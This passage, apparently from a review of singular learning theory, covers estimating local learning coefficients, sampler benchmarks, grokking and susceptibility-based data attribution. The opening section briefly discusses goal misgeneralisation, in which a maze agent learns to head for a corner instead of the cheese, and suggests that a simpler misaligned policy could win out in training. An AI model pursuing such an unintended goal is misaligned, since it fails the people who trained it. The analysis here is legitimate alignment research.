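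The prediction about transitions did not include the fall within the last phase. Elliott and colleagues suggest that SGD was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The free energy formula would favour such a move, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

They also connect the middle phase to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns an unintended goal that gives similar results to the intended one in training. If training had stopped in that phase, the mouse would have headed for the corner instead of the cheese. On their account, the posterior may still favour the simpler policy at that point, so this behaviour need not be a failure of optimisation. They suggest the same could apply to a misaligned policy that is simpler than the aligned one.

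The timing of the transitions is a harder test of the formula than their direction. Under the formula, a larger difference in regret should make a switch happen earlier, provided the difference in LLC stays the same. Discounting later rewards more heavily increases the incentive to abandon the random first policy, and the networks did abandon it sooner. By the paper's reasoning, placing the cheese at random more often should have a similar effect. But in the equation that Elliott and colleagues fitted to the move from the first phase to the second, raising the proportion of random positions from 40% to 60% delays the move by about 138 training steps. Learning may be slower when the cheese moves around more, which would be a property of gradient training that the free energy formula does not describe.

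## 2024 to 2026: how accurate the estimates are

Nobody has calculated the true LLC of the mouse's network, the small language model or ResNet18, so those experiments cannot show whether the estimates are correct. The 18-parameter autoencoder allowed a limited check, in which careful estimates were 6% to 16% too high. A better test needs large networks whose exact LLC is known. Miki Aoyagi's 2024 formula for deep linear networks made such a test possible.

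### Linear networks as a test case

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no ReLU or other nonlinear step in between. The result is the same as multiplying by a single matrix, the product of all the layers, but many different sets of layers have the same product. For example, one can multiply a layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer by that matrix's inverse without changing the output. The amount of this freedom depends on the ranks of the matrices. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in its output.

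Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among the network's global minima. If every layer has width d, the target matrix has rank r and there are at least d − r layers, it reduces to

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + (d − r)(d − r + 1)/4.

The first term is half the number of parameters needed to specify a matrix of rank r. The second is the amount added by keeping the remaining directions at zero. This table gives the full formula's values for networks of width 10 with a target of rank 5.

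| Layers | Parameters | Half the parameters | Lowest LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 47 |
| 5 | 500 | 250 | 45 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 45 |

Extra layers add many parameters but slightly lower the learning coefficient, so an estimator that only tracked model size would do badly on this test.

### Networks of up to 100 million parameters

When Lau, Murfet and Wei proposed the sampling method in 2023, they compared it with exact values only in models with two parameters. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested whether it was accurate in large networks. They generated 545 random linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to a hundred million. To vary the complexity of the targets, they gave each weight matrix a 50% chance of being replaced by one of random rank. The data sets contained 100,000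 or a million examples.

The estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely across the whole range, both when the sampler started at the parameters that had generated the data and when it started at a minimum that SGD had found after 50,000 steps. Lau and colleagues made these results the main evidence for accuracy in the published version of their paper. Both papers plot the errors but do not state an average. Some runs failed because the sampler diverged.

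This is good evidence that the method can work at scale, but the test was easier than ordinary use. Furman and Lau tuned the sampler once for each size class, following recommendations they had developed on linear networks, where they could measure each estimate's error. Someone studying a language model can't do that. Even within a size class, one setting did not suit every network. In some runs, the acceptance probability, which they used to detect numerical errors, was low, and they warn that those estimates may be poor.

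The data also contained no noise. Each label was exactly the output of the generating network, so at the true parameters every training example has zero loss and zero gradient. All minibatches therefore give the same gradient there, which doesn't happen with real data. The lack of noise also limits the SGD experiment, which was partly meant to check whether using the same data to train the network and to estimate its LLC causes errors. A linear network that fits this many noiseless examples perfectly has found the true matrix, so it also minimizes the population loss and cannot have overfitted.

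### The same function at different minima

Aoyagi's value is the lowest LLC among all global minima, but the sampler started at a random one, where the LLC can be considerably higher. Furman and Lau expected the difference to be small but said they were not certain. In the two-layer network from the table, the lowest LLC is 47. At a minimum where one of the two matrices is invertible, changing the other matrix alone can produce any small change in the product. The loss is then locally a sum of 100 squares, one for each entry of the product, so the LLC is 50. If the target is zero, the LLC at such a minimum is still 50 but the lowest is 37.5, so an estimate that matched Aoyagi's value exactly could be a quarter too low.

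*From Global to Local*, the 2025 benchmark by Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland, removes this ambiguity. They use a result by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi, which determines the LLC at any global minimum from the ranks of the layers and of the products of neighbouring layers. This allows them to construct two kinds of starting point with known LLCs:

- Special parameters are the most degenerate minima, where Aoyagi's formula is exact. These tests cover networks from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters.
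- Generic parameters are random minima, which are usually less degenerate. Calculating their LLCs requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, so these networks have at most about 10,000 parameters.

### Five samplers compared

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on these networks. One was plain SGLD, the method behind the autoencoder and ResNet18 estimates. Two others adapt their steps to recent gradients, using techniques from the optimisers RMSProp and Adam. The last two, SGHMC and SGNHT, add momentum.

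The experiments measured each sampler's relative error, the spread of its errors and the proportion of runs that diverged at different step sizes. Every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size, but for SGLD a significant fraction of runs diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. They also ordered pairs of networks correctly more often, and many applications need only the correct order.

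Plain SGLD uses one step size for every weight. That step size must be small enough for the steep directions, which makes movement along the shallow ones slow. RMSProp divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move further at each step.

RMSProp-SGLD and its Adam-like counterpart were about equally accurate, but Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-SGLD because its failures are easier to notice. Once its step size is too large, its estimates rise to many times the theoretical maximum of d/2, where d is the number of parameters, and large spikes appear in the loss trace. The Adam-like sampler gets worse gradually, and its traces show no obvious sign of a problem.

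To test whether these findings apply beyond linear networks, they estimated the LLCs of individual attention heads throughout the training of a four-layer language model. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves and returned no estimate when the step size was too large. Plain SGLD gave inconsistent curves and could return plausible but inaccurate estimates without warning, which is a problem for anyone relying on a single run. Nobody knows the true LLCs of these heads, however, so the consistent curves from RMSProp-SGLD could still be wrong.

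The errors also depended on how degenerate the minimum was. *From Global to Local* reports that SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic parameters but consistently too low at special ones, while the adaptive samplers' estimates were consistently too high at generic parameters. SGLD would therefore tend to exaggerate the difference between more and less degenerate networks, even if it ranked them correctly.

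Linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC always equals half the codimension of the set of minima, where the codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of that set. In general, half the codimension is only an upper limit on the LLC. For example, the loss w⁴ has a single minimum on a line, so half the codimension is 1/2, but the LLC is 1/4. The sampler's pull towards its starting point distorts the estimate most at minima like this one, which linear networks don't have.

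### Why there is no guarantee

Mathematicians have proved that SGLD samples the right distribution under conditions that limit how fast the gradient can grow. *From Global to Local* proves that deep linear networks violate these conditions. The loss of a network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so with two or more layers the gradient grows faster than linearly. Earlier theorems show that samplers of this type can diverge when the gradient grows this fast.

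The loss w⁴ shows why they can still work near a minimum. Without noise or a pull, a step moves the sampler from w to w − 2εnβw³. If w² is greater than 1/(εnβ), the step overshoots zero and lands further from it than it started, and the sampler diverges. With the settings that Furman and Lau used for their largest networks, this happens when |w| exceeds about 26. Most of the local posterior lies within about 0.1 of zero, so a chain that starts at the minimum has practically no chance of getting that far.

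This is only an illustration in one dimension. No one has yet proved how far an SGLD chain explores in practice or when its estimate can be trusted, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call this a central open problem. For now, confidence in the method depends on tests like theirs.

### Noise from minibatches

SGLD uses minibatches to compute both the losses it records and the gradients that determine its steps. Noise in the recorded losses averages out in the usual estimator, because it is as likely to be positive as negative. But noise in the gradients adds to the noise that SGLD injects on purpose, so the sampler spreads out too far and the estimate is too high. The effect grows with the step size and with the square of nβ. With the settings for the smallest linear networks, a weight whose gradient has a variance of 1 across examples receives about 2% more noise than it should. If the variance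 is 100, it receives almost three times the intended amount. The data in those experiments were noiseless, so the problem largely disappeared near the minimum.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, removes a bias that noisy losses cause in a different estimator. Toru Imai proposed that estimator in 2019. It uses the variance of the loss instead of its mean:

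λ ≈ (nβ)² · Var[Lₙ(w)].

The loss w² shows why this works. Under the density proportional to exp(−nβw²), the variance of w² is 1/(2(nβ)²), and multiplying by (nβ)² gives 1/2, the correct coefficient. The method does not require the loss at the minimum, which is unknown in the middle of training. But random differences between minibatches also add to the variance, and the factor (nβ)² makes this added variance very large.

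Cai solves this by evaluating the loss on several independent minibatches at each position of the sampler. These evaluations differ only because the minibatches differ, so Cai can measure the variance the minibatches add and subtract it. In a test on w² with artificial noise, where the correct value is 0.5, the estimate was 6.83 without the correction and 0.58 with it. Most of the remaining error comes from the sampler's finite steps.

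Cai also followed five small networks as they learned to classify MNIST digits. Between the 40th and 100th passes through the training data, the uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. Minibatch noise had reversed the apparent trend. This matters for developmental interpretability, which relies more on the direction of change than on absolute values.

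The correction applies only to the recorded losses and not to the gradient noise in the sampler, so it does not solve the problem for the usual estimator. The rise after epoch 40 is also hard to interpret. Cai found that removing the linear part of the loss eliminated the rise, so it may reflect the slope of the loss at the checkpoint more than its degeneracy.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

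An LLC estimate can be negative even when the sampler stays close to its starting point, because the sampler moves to lower losses if the checkpoint is not at a minimum.

Cai calculates this effect for a loss that is a simple slope with gradient g. The pull with strength γ keeps the sampler from sliding away completely, and the usual estimate becomes

−(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

With a gradient of length 1, nβ = 30 and γ = 100, this estimate is −9. Raising nβ to 100 makes it −100. The variance-based estimate has the same magnitude but is positive. Neither estimate measures degeneracy, because a straight slope has no minimum.

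The MNIST networks show how large the effect can be. After one epoch, the usual estimate averaged −3,161. It became positive after the eighth epoch and reached 253 at epoch 40 and 373 at epoch 100. A slope can lower an estimate without making it negative, so the change of sign has no special meaning. As training levels off and the gradient shrinks, the estimate rises even if nothing else changes. This could have contributed to the early rises in other studies of training, although nobody has measured by how much.

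The same problem may affect one of the ResNet18 experiments. Lau and colleagues trained networks with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and found that a stronger penalty went with a lower LLC estimate. They interpret this as further evidence that regularisation leads to simpler networks. But they left the penalty out of the loss used for sampling. A network that minimises the penalised loss is generally not at a minimum of the original loss, and the slope of the original loss there gets steeper as the penalty increases, unless the weights shrink enough to compensate. Part of the decrease in the LLC estimate could therefore come from this slope.

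### In defence of estimates made during training

Researchers have offered several reasons to use the estimator during training anyway. Hoogland, Wang and their colleagues guessed that it might be measuring the LLC of some other function that does have a minimum at the checkpoint. Furman and Lau constructed such a function for linear networks by replacing the labels in the training data with the network's own current outputs before each estimate. The checkpoint then fits the data perfectly, so it is a global minimum and the LLC is well defined.

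They tried this on networks with five inputs and five outputs, starting from very small weights. Such a network learns the target one direction at a time, so the rank of the product of its weight matrices increases in steps. At each step, the loss fell and the LLC estimate rose.

But if the hidden layers were wider than ten units, Aoyagi's formula gives a true LLC of 12.5 for every rank from 0 to 5, whatever the number of layers. The LLC cannot be higher at other minima either, because the loss depends only on the 25 entries of the product. In that case, the rises must have come from something other than a change in the true LLC.

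The likely cause is that the chains were too short. Over 100 steps of size 10⁻⁶, the injected noise moves each weight by only about 0.01. While the network's weights are tiny, this movement hardly affects the product of the layers, so the recorded loss barely increases. Once the network has learned a direction, its weights are larger and the same movement has more effect. The estimator did detect each change, as Furman and Lau claim, but probably by responding to curvature. They acknowledge that in linear networks the training loss reveals the same changes.

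Lau and colleagues had already relied on a more modest defence for ResNet18, that the absolute values do not matter as long as the order is right. The better samplers in the benchmark usually ranked linear networks correctly, which gives this defence some support. But those networks were exactly at a minimum. A ranking of checkpoints from one training run also depends on how steep the loss is at each one, which the benchmark does not cover.

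Cai gives up the claim to measure the LLC during training. In this view, the estimate describes how the loss fluctuates within a chosen distance of a checkpoint, and researchers should report that distance with the estimate. This claim is easier to defend, and researchers can still use the estimate to detect when a network reorganises. But if the checkpoint is not at a minimum of the loss, Watanabe's theorems no longer connect the estimate to the free energy, so researchers cannot conclude from it alone that a Bayesian phase transition has occurred.

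### An exact value for part of an attention head

Researchers have also begun to derive exact values for components of transformers. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) studies the query and key matrices, A and B, which determine how much weight an attention head gives each position. Each matrix has d rows, one for each component of the vectors the head reads, and k columns, where k is the head's own, smaller dimension. The attention weights depend on A and B only through the product ABᵀ.

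As in a linear network, one can multiply A by an invertible matrix and adjust B to compensate. This leaves k² directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. If the rest of the network is fixed and a known teacher with a product of rank k generates the data, the LLC is

λ = (2dk − k²)/2.

With d = 10 and k = 2, there are 40 parameters and λ is 18. The result also requires that every change in ABᵀ has a visible effect. A change that only adds the same constant to all the scores at one position would violate this condition, because attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Whether the condition holds depends on the data, and the researchers say it has to be verified in each case.

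Varadarajan and colleagues propose the exact value as a target for LLC estimates. Comparing estimates with it would test whether a sampler can handle continuous symmetries in a realistic component, but the singularity is mild, since the loss is locally a sum of squares. A harder test would use a teacher whose product has rank below k. Varadarajan and colleagues show that the loss near the solution then behaves like that of a two-layer linear network. For d = 10, k = 2 and a teacher of rank 1, Aoyagi's formula gives an LLC of 14 where the unused column of each matrix is zero. The new test would therefore add attention but involve the same kinds of singularity as before. It would not show how the estimator performs at minima like that of w⁴, where the LLC is less than half the codimension.

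## 2023 to 2026: tests on networks that generalise late

In the experiments on staged training, the loss usually fell at each transition. Some networks change drastically without such a drop. They memorise their training examples and, long afterwards, suddenly start to answer new ones correctly. Power and colleagues described this in 2022 and called it grokking.

The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 53, 40 plus 20 is 60 − 53 = 7. There are 53² = 2,809 possible pairs of numbers, and a researcher might train a network on 40% of them and test it on the rest. The network soon gets every training pair right but does poorly on the others for a long time. Then its test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out that a small transformer did this by learning to represent numbers as angles and add the angles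 with trigonometric identities, which works for every pair.

Singular learning theory seems well suited to this case. A network can fit the training pairs by storing a table of answers or by learning the rule. Both give almost zero training loss, so they differ mainly in complexity. The table should have the higher LLC because each stored answer constrains the weights further.

But the free energy formula does not explain the delay. Without its constant terms, the formula allows no transition between solutions of equal loss, so a Bayesian learner would prefer the rule from the start.

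The LLC is defined at minima of the population loss, but a network that has only memorised its training set has a high population loss. To compare the memorising and generalising solutions, researchers have to treat the training set as if it were the whole data distribution.

### Rules and tables

At a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023, Panickssery and Vaintrob estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) of networks trained to add modulo p (*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, 2023). They trained five networks for each value of p, with network sizes ranging from roughly 500 to 8,000 neurons. Among networks that had learned the rule, the estimate grew almost exactly in proportion to p, with a slope of about 8.

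They had calculated that the simplest solution has an effective dimension of 4p, so the estimates were about twice the expected value. They suggested that the networks needed at least two copies of the basic circuit, since each had learned at least four. However, their definition makes the coefficient twice λ, so the size of the discrepancy depends on whether the plotted estimates follow the same convention.

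For comparison, they trained networks on random tables, in which each pair of numbers has an arbitrary answer, so the network can only memorise the answers. The estimate for these networks grew roughly as p². Up to p = 25, it matched the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. At p = 25, the two trends give estimates of about 500 for a random table and 200 for the rule.

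The exact match may be partly a coincidence. The random operation was commutative, so a + b and b + a had the same answer, and a sample of 500 pairs would contain only about 308 distinct facts. The theory also gives no obvious reason for each example to add exactly 1. The difference between linear and quadratic growth is more convincing, though it compares networks trained on different tasks rather than two solutions to the same task. The ranges of p also barely overlapped. The memorising results were reliable only up to 25, and 23 was the only prime in the overlap.

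Taken at face value, the trends imply that the rule is simpler than a table once there are more than about 8p training examples. For p = 53 that is 424, or 15% of all pairs. The trends also show that the formula explains little about the delay. At p = 25, with 500 examples and equal loss, the rule's free energy would be lower by 300·log 500, or about 1,860, so the posterior would put practically no weight on the table.

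### Exact coefficients for a quadratic network

In *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for the LLC in a network simple enough to analyse, because estimates alone cannot show whether the LLC really differs between the two solutions. Each of the network's K hidden units adds one weight for the first number and one for the second, and squares the sum. The p outputs are weighted sums of these squares.

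For a network that has learned the rule, they give

λ = ½·K_eff·(3p − 1),

where K_eff is the number of hidden units still in use. Each such unit has 2p input weights and p output weights. One direction has no effect, because doubling the input weights and dividing the output weights by four leaves the output unchanged. The other 3p − 1 directions each add 1/2.

The analysis of memorisation assumes that the input weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights learn. When K is much smaller than p², the coefficient lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK. With these inputs the upper value is exact, because combinations of such squares can reproduce any function of the two numbers.

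These formulas support the paper's account of grokking as a move to a lower LLC only if most of the hidden units become inactive. In Cullen and colleagues' main example, p = 53 and K = 1,024, so the memorising coefficient is 27,136. If all the units remain active, the coefficient for the rule is 80,896, about three times as high. It falls below the memorising value only if 343 or fewer units remain active.

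The comparison is also uneven because the memorising formula counts only the output weights, while the formula for the rule counts both layers. The memorising formula also assumes that the network fits all p² pairs, including those it has not seen, but a network that did this would have done more than memorise. In general, 1,024 random units could not fit all 2,809 pairs.

Cullen and colleagues found that the estimate grows linearly with both p and K, as their formula predicts. But the memorising coefficient, the coefficient for the rule with all units active, and the total number of weights (3pK) all grow almost in proportion to pK. The result therefore doesn't distinguish between the two solutions, or between the LLC and a simple parameter count.

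Cullen and colleagues did not try to match the absolute values, because changing the sampler's settings changed the estimate for the same network by orders of magnitude. A match was not plausible with the settings they used. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 80,896 would mean that the sampled networks' average loss was about 2,700 higher than the trained network's, but a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only about 0.5.

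The growth with width also conflicts with the hackathon results. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that their largest networks, with more than three times as many parameters as the smallest, had only slightly higher estimates. At p = 53, networks with four to seven circuits had estimates within about 10% of each other. They took this as a sign that the estimate reflects a network's solution more than its size. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a wide network's solution is not just a small network's solution with spare units attached. The two studies used different architectures and sampler settings, either of which could explain the disagreement.

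### Estimates and the difficulty of the task

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) asked whether the free energy could predict when a network groks, and ran three experiments on how the LLC estimate changes as a task gets harder.

The most successful test used two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a narrow middle layer of width r. The theoretical learning coefficient is 100r − 0.5r², and the curve fitted to the estimates had the terms 87.3r − 0.43r². The shape is right, but the linear term is about 13% too small and the quadratic term 14%. In small autoencoders, the estimate grew linearly with the dimension of the data, which no theory had predicted.

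The third experiment fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000. These are regular models, so λ should be about half the degree, but the estimates were lower. Lakkapragada's explanation is that restricting the inputs to an interval such as [−0.5, 0.5] makes the model singular, because different coefficients could give the same function there. That cannot be right, since two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere.

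A more likely cause is that high powers of x are almost zero on such an interval. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x²⁰ never exceeds one millionth, so its coefficient hardly affects the loss and behaves like a free parameter in a finite sampling run. The 500 data points also could not determine 1,000 coefficients. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the estimator than about the LLC.

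A footnote reports the opposite ranking on a task with sine waves, where a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower estimate than a generalising linear model built from sine waves. This does not contradict the theory, because λ depends on the model as well as the function. But a lower estimate is not evidence of better generalisation when the architectures differ.

### Before the test accuracy, or with it?

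In 2023 Murfet thought that the learning coefficient might show transitions before test performance did. Grokking is a good test of this because test accuracy improves late in training, and the sampler that estimates the coefficient uses only the training examples.

Panickssery and Vaintrob reported that their estimates during training closely followed the test loss. A reader of the post was not persuaded. The estimate began to climb more steeply at about the right time, but the reader could not identify when generalisation started, and thought the falling training loss might explain the climb. The worry is reasonable, since an estimate can rise simply because the slope of the loss shrinks.

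The researchers had tried to prevent this by restricting the sampler to directions at right angles to the gradient at the checkpoint. This removes the slope at the starting point, but the loss may still curve downwards in those directions. Their networks also generalised early in training, so there was little delay in which to look for a warning.

Cullen and colleagues studied networks with longer delays before generalising. They trained them for up to 100,000 passes through the data and saved a checkpoint every 100. The LLC estimate closely tracked the loss on unseen pairs across several moduli, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay. They describe the two as falling at the same time.

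Test loss can start to fall before test accuracy rises, because accuracy changes only when the network scores the correct answer above all the others. The LLC estimate may therefore give some warning of the jump in accuracy, but no more than the test loss would. Curvature at right angles to the main directions of training seems to give more. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments with six operations modulo 97, this curvature rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the networks generalised. Neither study of LLC estimates during training reports a comparable lead.

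### How long the delay lasts

Lakkapragada tried to predict the delay between memorising and generalising by analogy with the Arrhenius law in chemistry, in which the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. The proposal was that the delay depends exponentially on the change in free energy.

To test this, Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, which took more than seven days of computing. Only 168 grokked. Among those, the logarithm of the delay tended to fall as the measured change in free energy grew, but the fit had a low R², so the change in free energy explained little of the variation. Leaving out the other 332 runs could also have distorted the relationship, since some of them might have generalised with more training.

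Even the direction of the trend is hard to interpret. The paper defines the change as the earlier free energy minus the later one, which is positive when the free energy falls, but then states that it is negative. With either sign, the proposed formula predicts an upward slope if the temperature is positive, yet the paper counts the downward slope as support.

The second test used 60 copies of the toy autoencoder. This time the slope was upward, but it reversed when Lakkapragada used a cruder method to detect the transitions. Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

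The chemical analogy suggests why the prediction might fail. In the Arrhenius law, the reaction rate depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, which can't be determined from the difference between their energies. Hydrogen and oxygen release a lot of energy when they form water, yet a mixture of them can sit unchanged at room temperature until a spark ignites it. LLC estimates before and after grokking describe only the two end states. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating the barrier as future work.

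Cullen and colleagues studied how the delay varies with the learning rate. They measured the severity of grokking as the gap between training and test accuracy, averaged over the whole run. If a network memorises at once and its test accuracy stays at zero for 40% of training before jumping to 100%, its severity is 0.4. Runs that never generalise count as zero. At higher learning rates, grokking was less severe and the LLC estimate had a lower peak. They suggest that larger steps steer the network away from sharp, complex solutions, though they stress that this is an interpretation rather than a derivation.

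A simpler possibility is that a higher learning rate only makes the network move faster. Doubling the rate roughly doubles the distance covered in each step, so a network following exactly the same path would reach the general solution in half the time. The measured severity would then halve without any change in the geometry the network encountered. Greater speed alone would not explain the lower peak in the estimate, so the peak is the better evidence for their view.

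Most other explanations of the delay in generalising concern training itself. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2023 that a network first fits the data with almost fixed internal features and only later learns useful ones. Liu and colleagues linked grokking to the size of the weights, and found that constraining this size could suppress or induce grokking. Critics have since used a mean-field analysis of modular addition to argue against singular learning theory. Cullen and colleagues take the order of their two phases from Tian's similar account of gradient training, and use the LLC only to compare the solutions at either end.

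## 2025 and 2026: from tracking development to steering it through data

An LLC estimate can show that a network has reorganised, but not which training examples caused the change. One hope in the 2023 agenda was that developers could one day intervene while structure was forming, and training data is much of what developers control. In 2025 researchers at Timaeus and their collaborators began to measure how parts of a network respond to particular data, and by 2026 they were using these measurements to choose training data.

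### Alignment methods work through data

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argued for this change in *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper from February 2025. They begin with current alignment methods, which include fine-tuning a model on examples of desired behaviour and training it on human preferences or on feedback based on written principles. All of these methods change the data distribution that the model effectively learns from, and none sets the model's internal structure directly. The data shape the loss landscape, which guides training, and training produces the structure that determines how the model behaves in new situations.

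Two models with the same training loss can compute their answers differently, and may therefore behave differently once deployed. Standard tests are not enough to rule this out. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI development to industrial chemistry, except that chemists know in advance what they will get. They conclude that aligning powerful models through data requires a science of how data shape structure and how structure determines generalisation.

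The paper uses the free energy formula to argue that a simpler, misaligned solution can hold most of the posterior until there are enough examples, even if the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly and the aligned solution has the lowest loss. This applies to trained networks only if SGD finds the solutions that the posterior favours, which the paper states as a hypothesis. The formula also gives no reason to think that misaligned solutions are simpler than aligned ones.

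The paper considers two objections, that alignment may not require understanding structure and that this understanding may be out of reach. It replies that a shallow, empirical understanding is not a safe basis for a powerful technology, and that a difficult project can still be necessary. This is a reasonable case for studying how data shape structure, but it does not show that singular learning theory is the right tool.

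Timaeus's aims had changed since 2024. Its founders' earlier program depended on many important structures forming in phase transitions. The new argument does not require this, because data could shape structure gradually and still determine how a model generalises. It is also closer to Kosoy's view that the agenda should centre on generalisation.

### Susceptibilities

In April 2025, *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues) introduced susceptibilities as a way to measure the link between data and structure. In physics, a susceptibility measures how much a material's magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field. For a trained network, it measures how much the average of some quantity φ(w) over the local posterior changes when the data distribution changes slightly.

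Suppose a small share h of new data replaces some of the original data. If ΔL(w) is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data, the loss on the mixture is L(w) + hΔL(w). The average of φ is then

⟨φ⟩ₕ = ∫ φ(w)·exp(−nβ[L(w) + hΔL(w)])·g(w) dw ÷ ∫ exp(−nβ[L(w) + hΔL(w)])·g(w) dw,

where g(w) is the Gaussian pull towards the trained parameters. Differentiating with respect to h produces a factor of −nβΔL(w) inside each integral. By the quotient rule, the derivative at h = 0 is

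−nβ⟨φΔL⟩ + nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩.

The average of a product minus the product of the averages is a covariance. Dividing by nβ therefore gives the susceptibility

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

This covariance involves only the posterior for the original data, so researchers do not have to retrain the network or sample again for each new data set. They run SGLD around the trained parameters, record φ and the losses at each step, and compute the covariance.

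The formula gives the right answer for a model with a single weight w. Let the original loss be w² and the loss on the new data (w − 1)², so that ΔL = 1 − 2w. If φ is w itself and there is no pull, the susceptibility is twice the variance of w, or 1/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1, so the average of w should move from 0 to h, which is where the mixture's loss has its minimum.

Baker and colleagues choose a φ that isolates one component, such as an attention head. They freeze the other weights and let φ be the increase in loss as the component's weights vary. Multiplying the average of this φ by nβ gives the weight-refined LLC estimate, so they describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC.

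The two differ because φ keeps the original loss while the data change. Suppose the loss is w² on the original data and 2w² on the new data. The LLC is 1/2 in both cases, but the new data confine w more tightly, so the average of w² falls and the susceptibility is negative.

The new data can also be a single token in a single context. A negative value, relative to the average token, means that changes to the head's weights that make this token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss. We would expect this if the head helps predict the token. Baker and colleagues call this "expression" and the opposite case "suppression".

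### What the responses recover

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues had studied in 2024. They calculated each head's susceptibility to 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer separately to find the main patterns in these responses.

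The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly uniform across heads and mainly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. There are 127 ways to split the eight heads of a layer into two groups, so this match is unlikely to be due to chance. The same separation held in all four training runs examined. A third component was loosely related to heads that match brackets.

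The researchers already knew which heads belonged to the circuit, so this recovered known structure. They also chose the categories used to label the tokens. But the responses correlated only weakly with the loss on each token and with the effect of removing a head, so they did not merely duplicate these simpler measurements.

In *Towards Spectroscopy* (January 2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues looked for unknown structure in Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters. They represented each of 780,000 tokens in context by a list of susceptibilities, one for each attention head. They then connected tokens with similar lists and searched for groups with low conductance, the fraction of a group's connections that lead outside it. A group with 10 of its 100 connections leading outside would have a conductance of about 0.1, while a random group has a conductance near 1.

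This search found 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token. For example, asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks that mark italics fall in different clusters, as do opening brackets in f(x) and in lists numbered (a), (b), (c). Other clusters group different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. A language model labeled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, they judged that most had a single theme that described more than 90% of their tokens.

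Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by treating each token's response as a weighted sum of the model's responses to patterns in the text. The weights depend only on the data and describe how much each pattern accounts for the token following its context. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore produce similar responses. This explanation is hard to test directly because calculating the patterns exactly would require the full probability distribution of the text.

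They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool that breaks a network's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature. The features came from the larger Pythia-70M because none were available for the 14M model, so the match rate is hard to interpret.

The same groups of tokens stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but a direct search of those larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters. The researchers suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, or that these models respond to so many patterns that the clusters become hard to separate. Most of the examples they describe concern grammar, punctuation, code or mathematical notation, rather than the goals or values that matter for alignment.

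### When an example matters

A related quantity, which statisticians call influence, measures how one training example affects the model's performance on another. The classical formula requires the inverse of the Hessian, which does not exist at a degenerate minimum. The Bayesian version is minus the covariance between the losses on the two examples, so it is a susceptibility in which φ is the loss on the second example.

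Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argued in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, from October 2025, that influence should change during training. Suppose the posterior is moving from region U to region V, with shares p and 1 − p. Apart from the covariance within each region, the two losses then have an extra covariance of

p(1 − p) · (change in the first loss from U to V) · (change in the second loss from U to V).

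If moving between regions U and V lowers the two losses by 1 and 2, the shift contributes a term to their covariance that is 0.5 when the posterior is evenly split and 0.095 when 95% of it is in one region. Influence may therefore peak at a transition, most strongly for the examples whose loss changes most. It may also change sign, because the covariance within U can differ from that within V.

They first tested this in a two-layer linear network that learns the properties of animals and plants. It first learns to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on the dog at first helps the network learn about the sparrow, since both are animals. Later, when the network has to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog hinders learning about the sparrow. The influence of one example on another peaks as each distinction forms.

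Retraining confirmed that these changes are real. When the researchers removed the dog for 100 passes through the data at different times, the effect on the cat was greatest near the peak in measured influence. However, they also derived the rise and fall of influence from the equations of gradient training, without using a posterior. The local sampler stays around one checkpoint, so it does not directly measure a posterior split between two regions. The result supports the claim that influence changes, but does not specifically support the Bayesian explanation.

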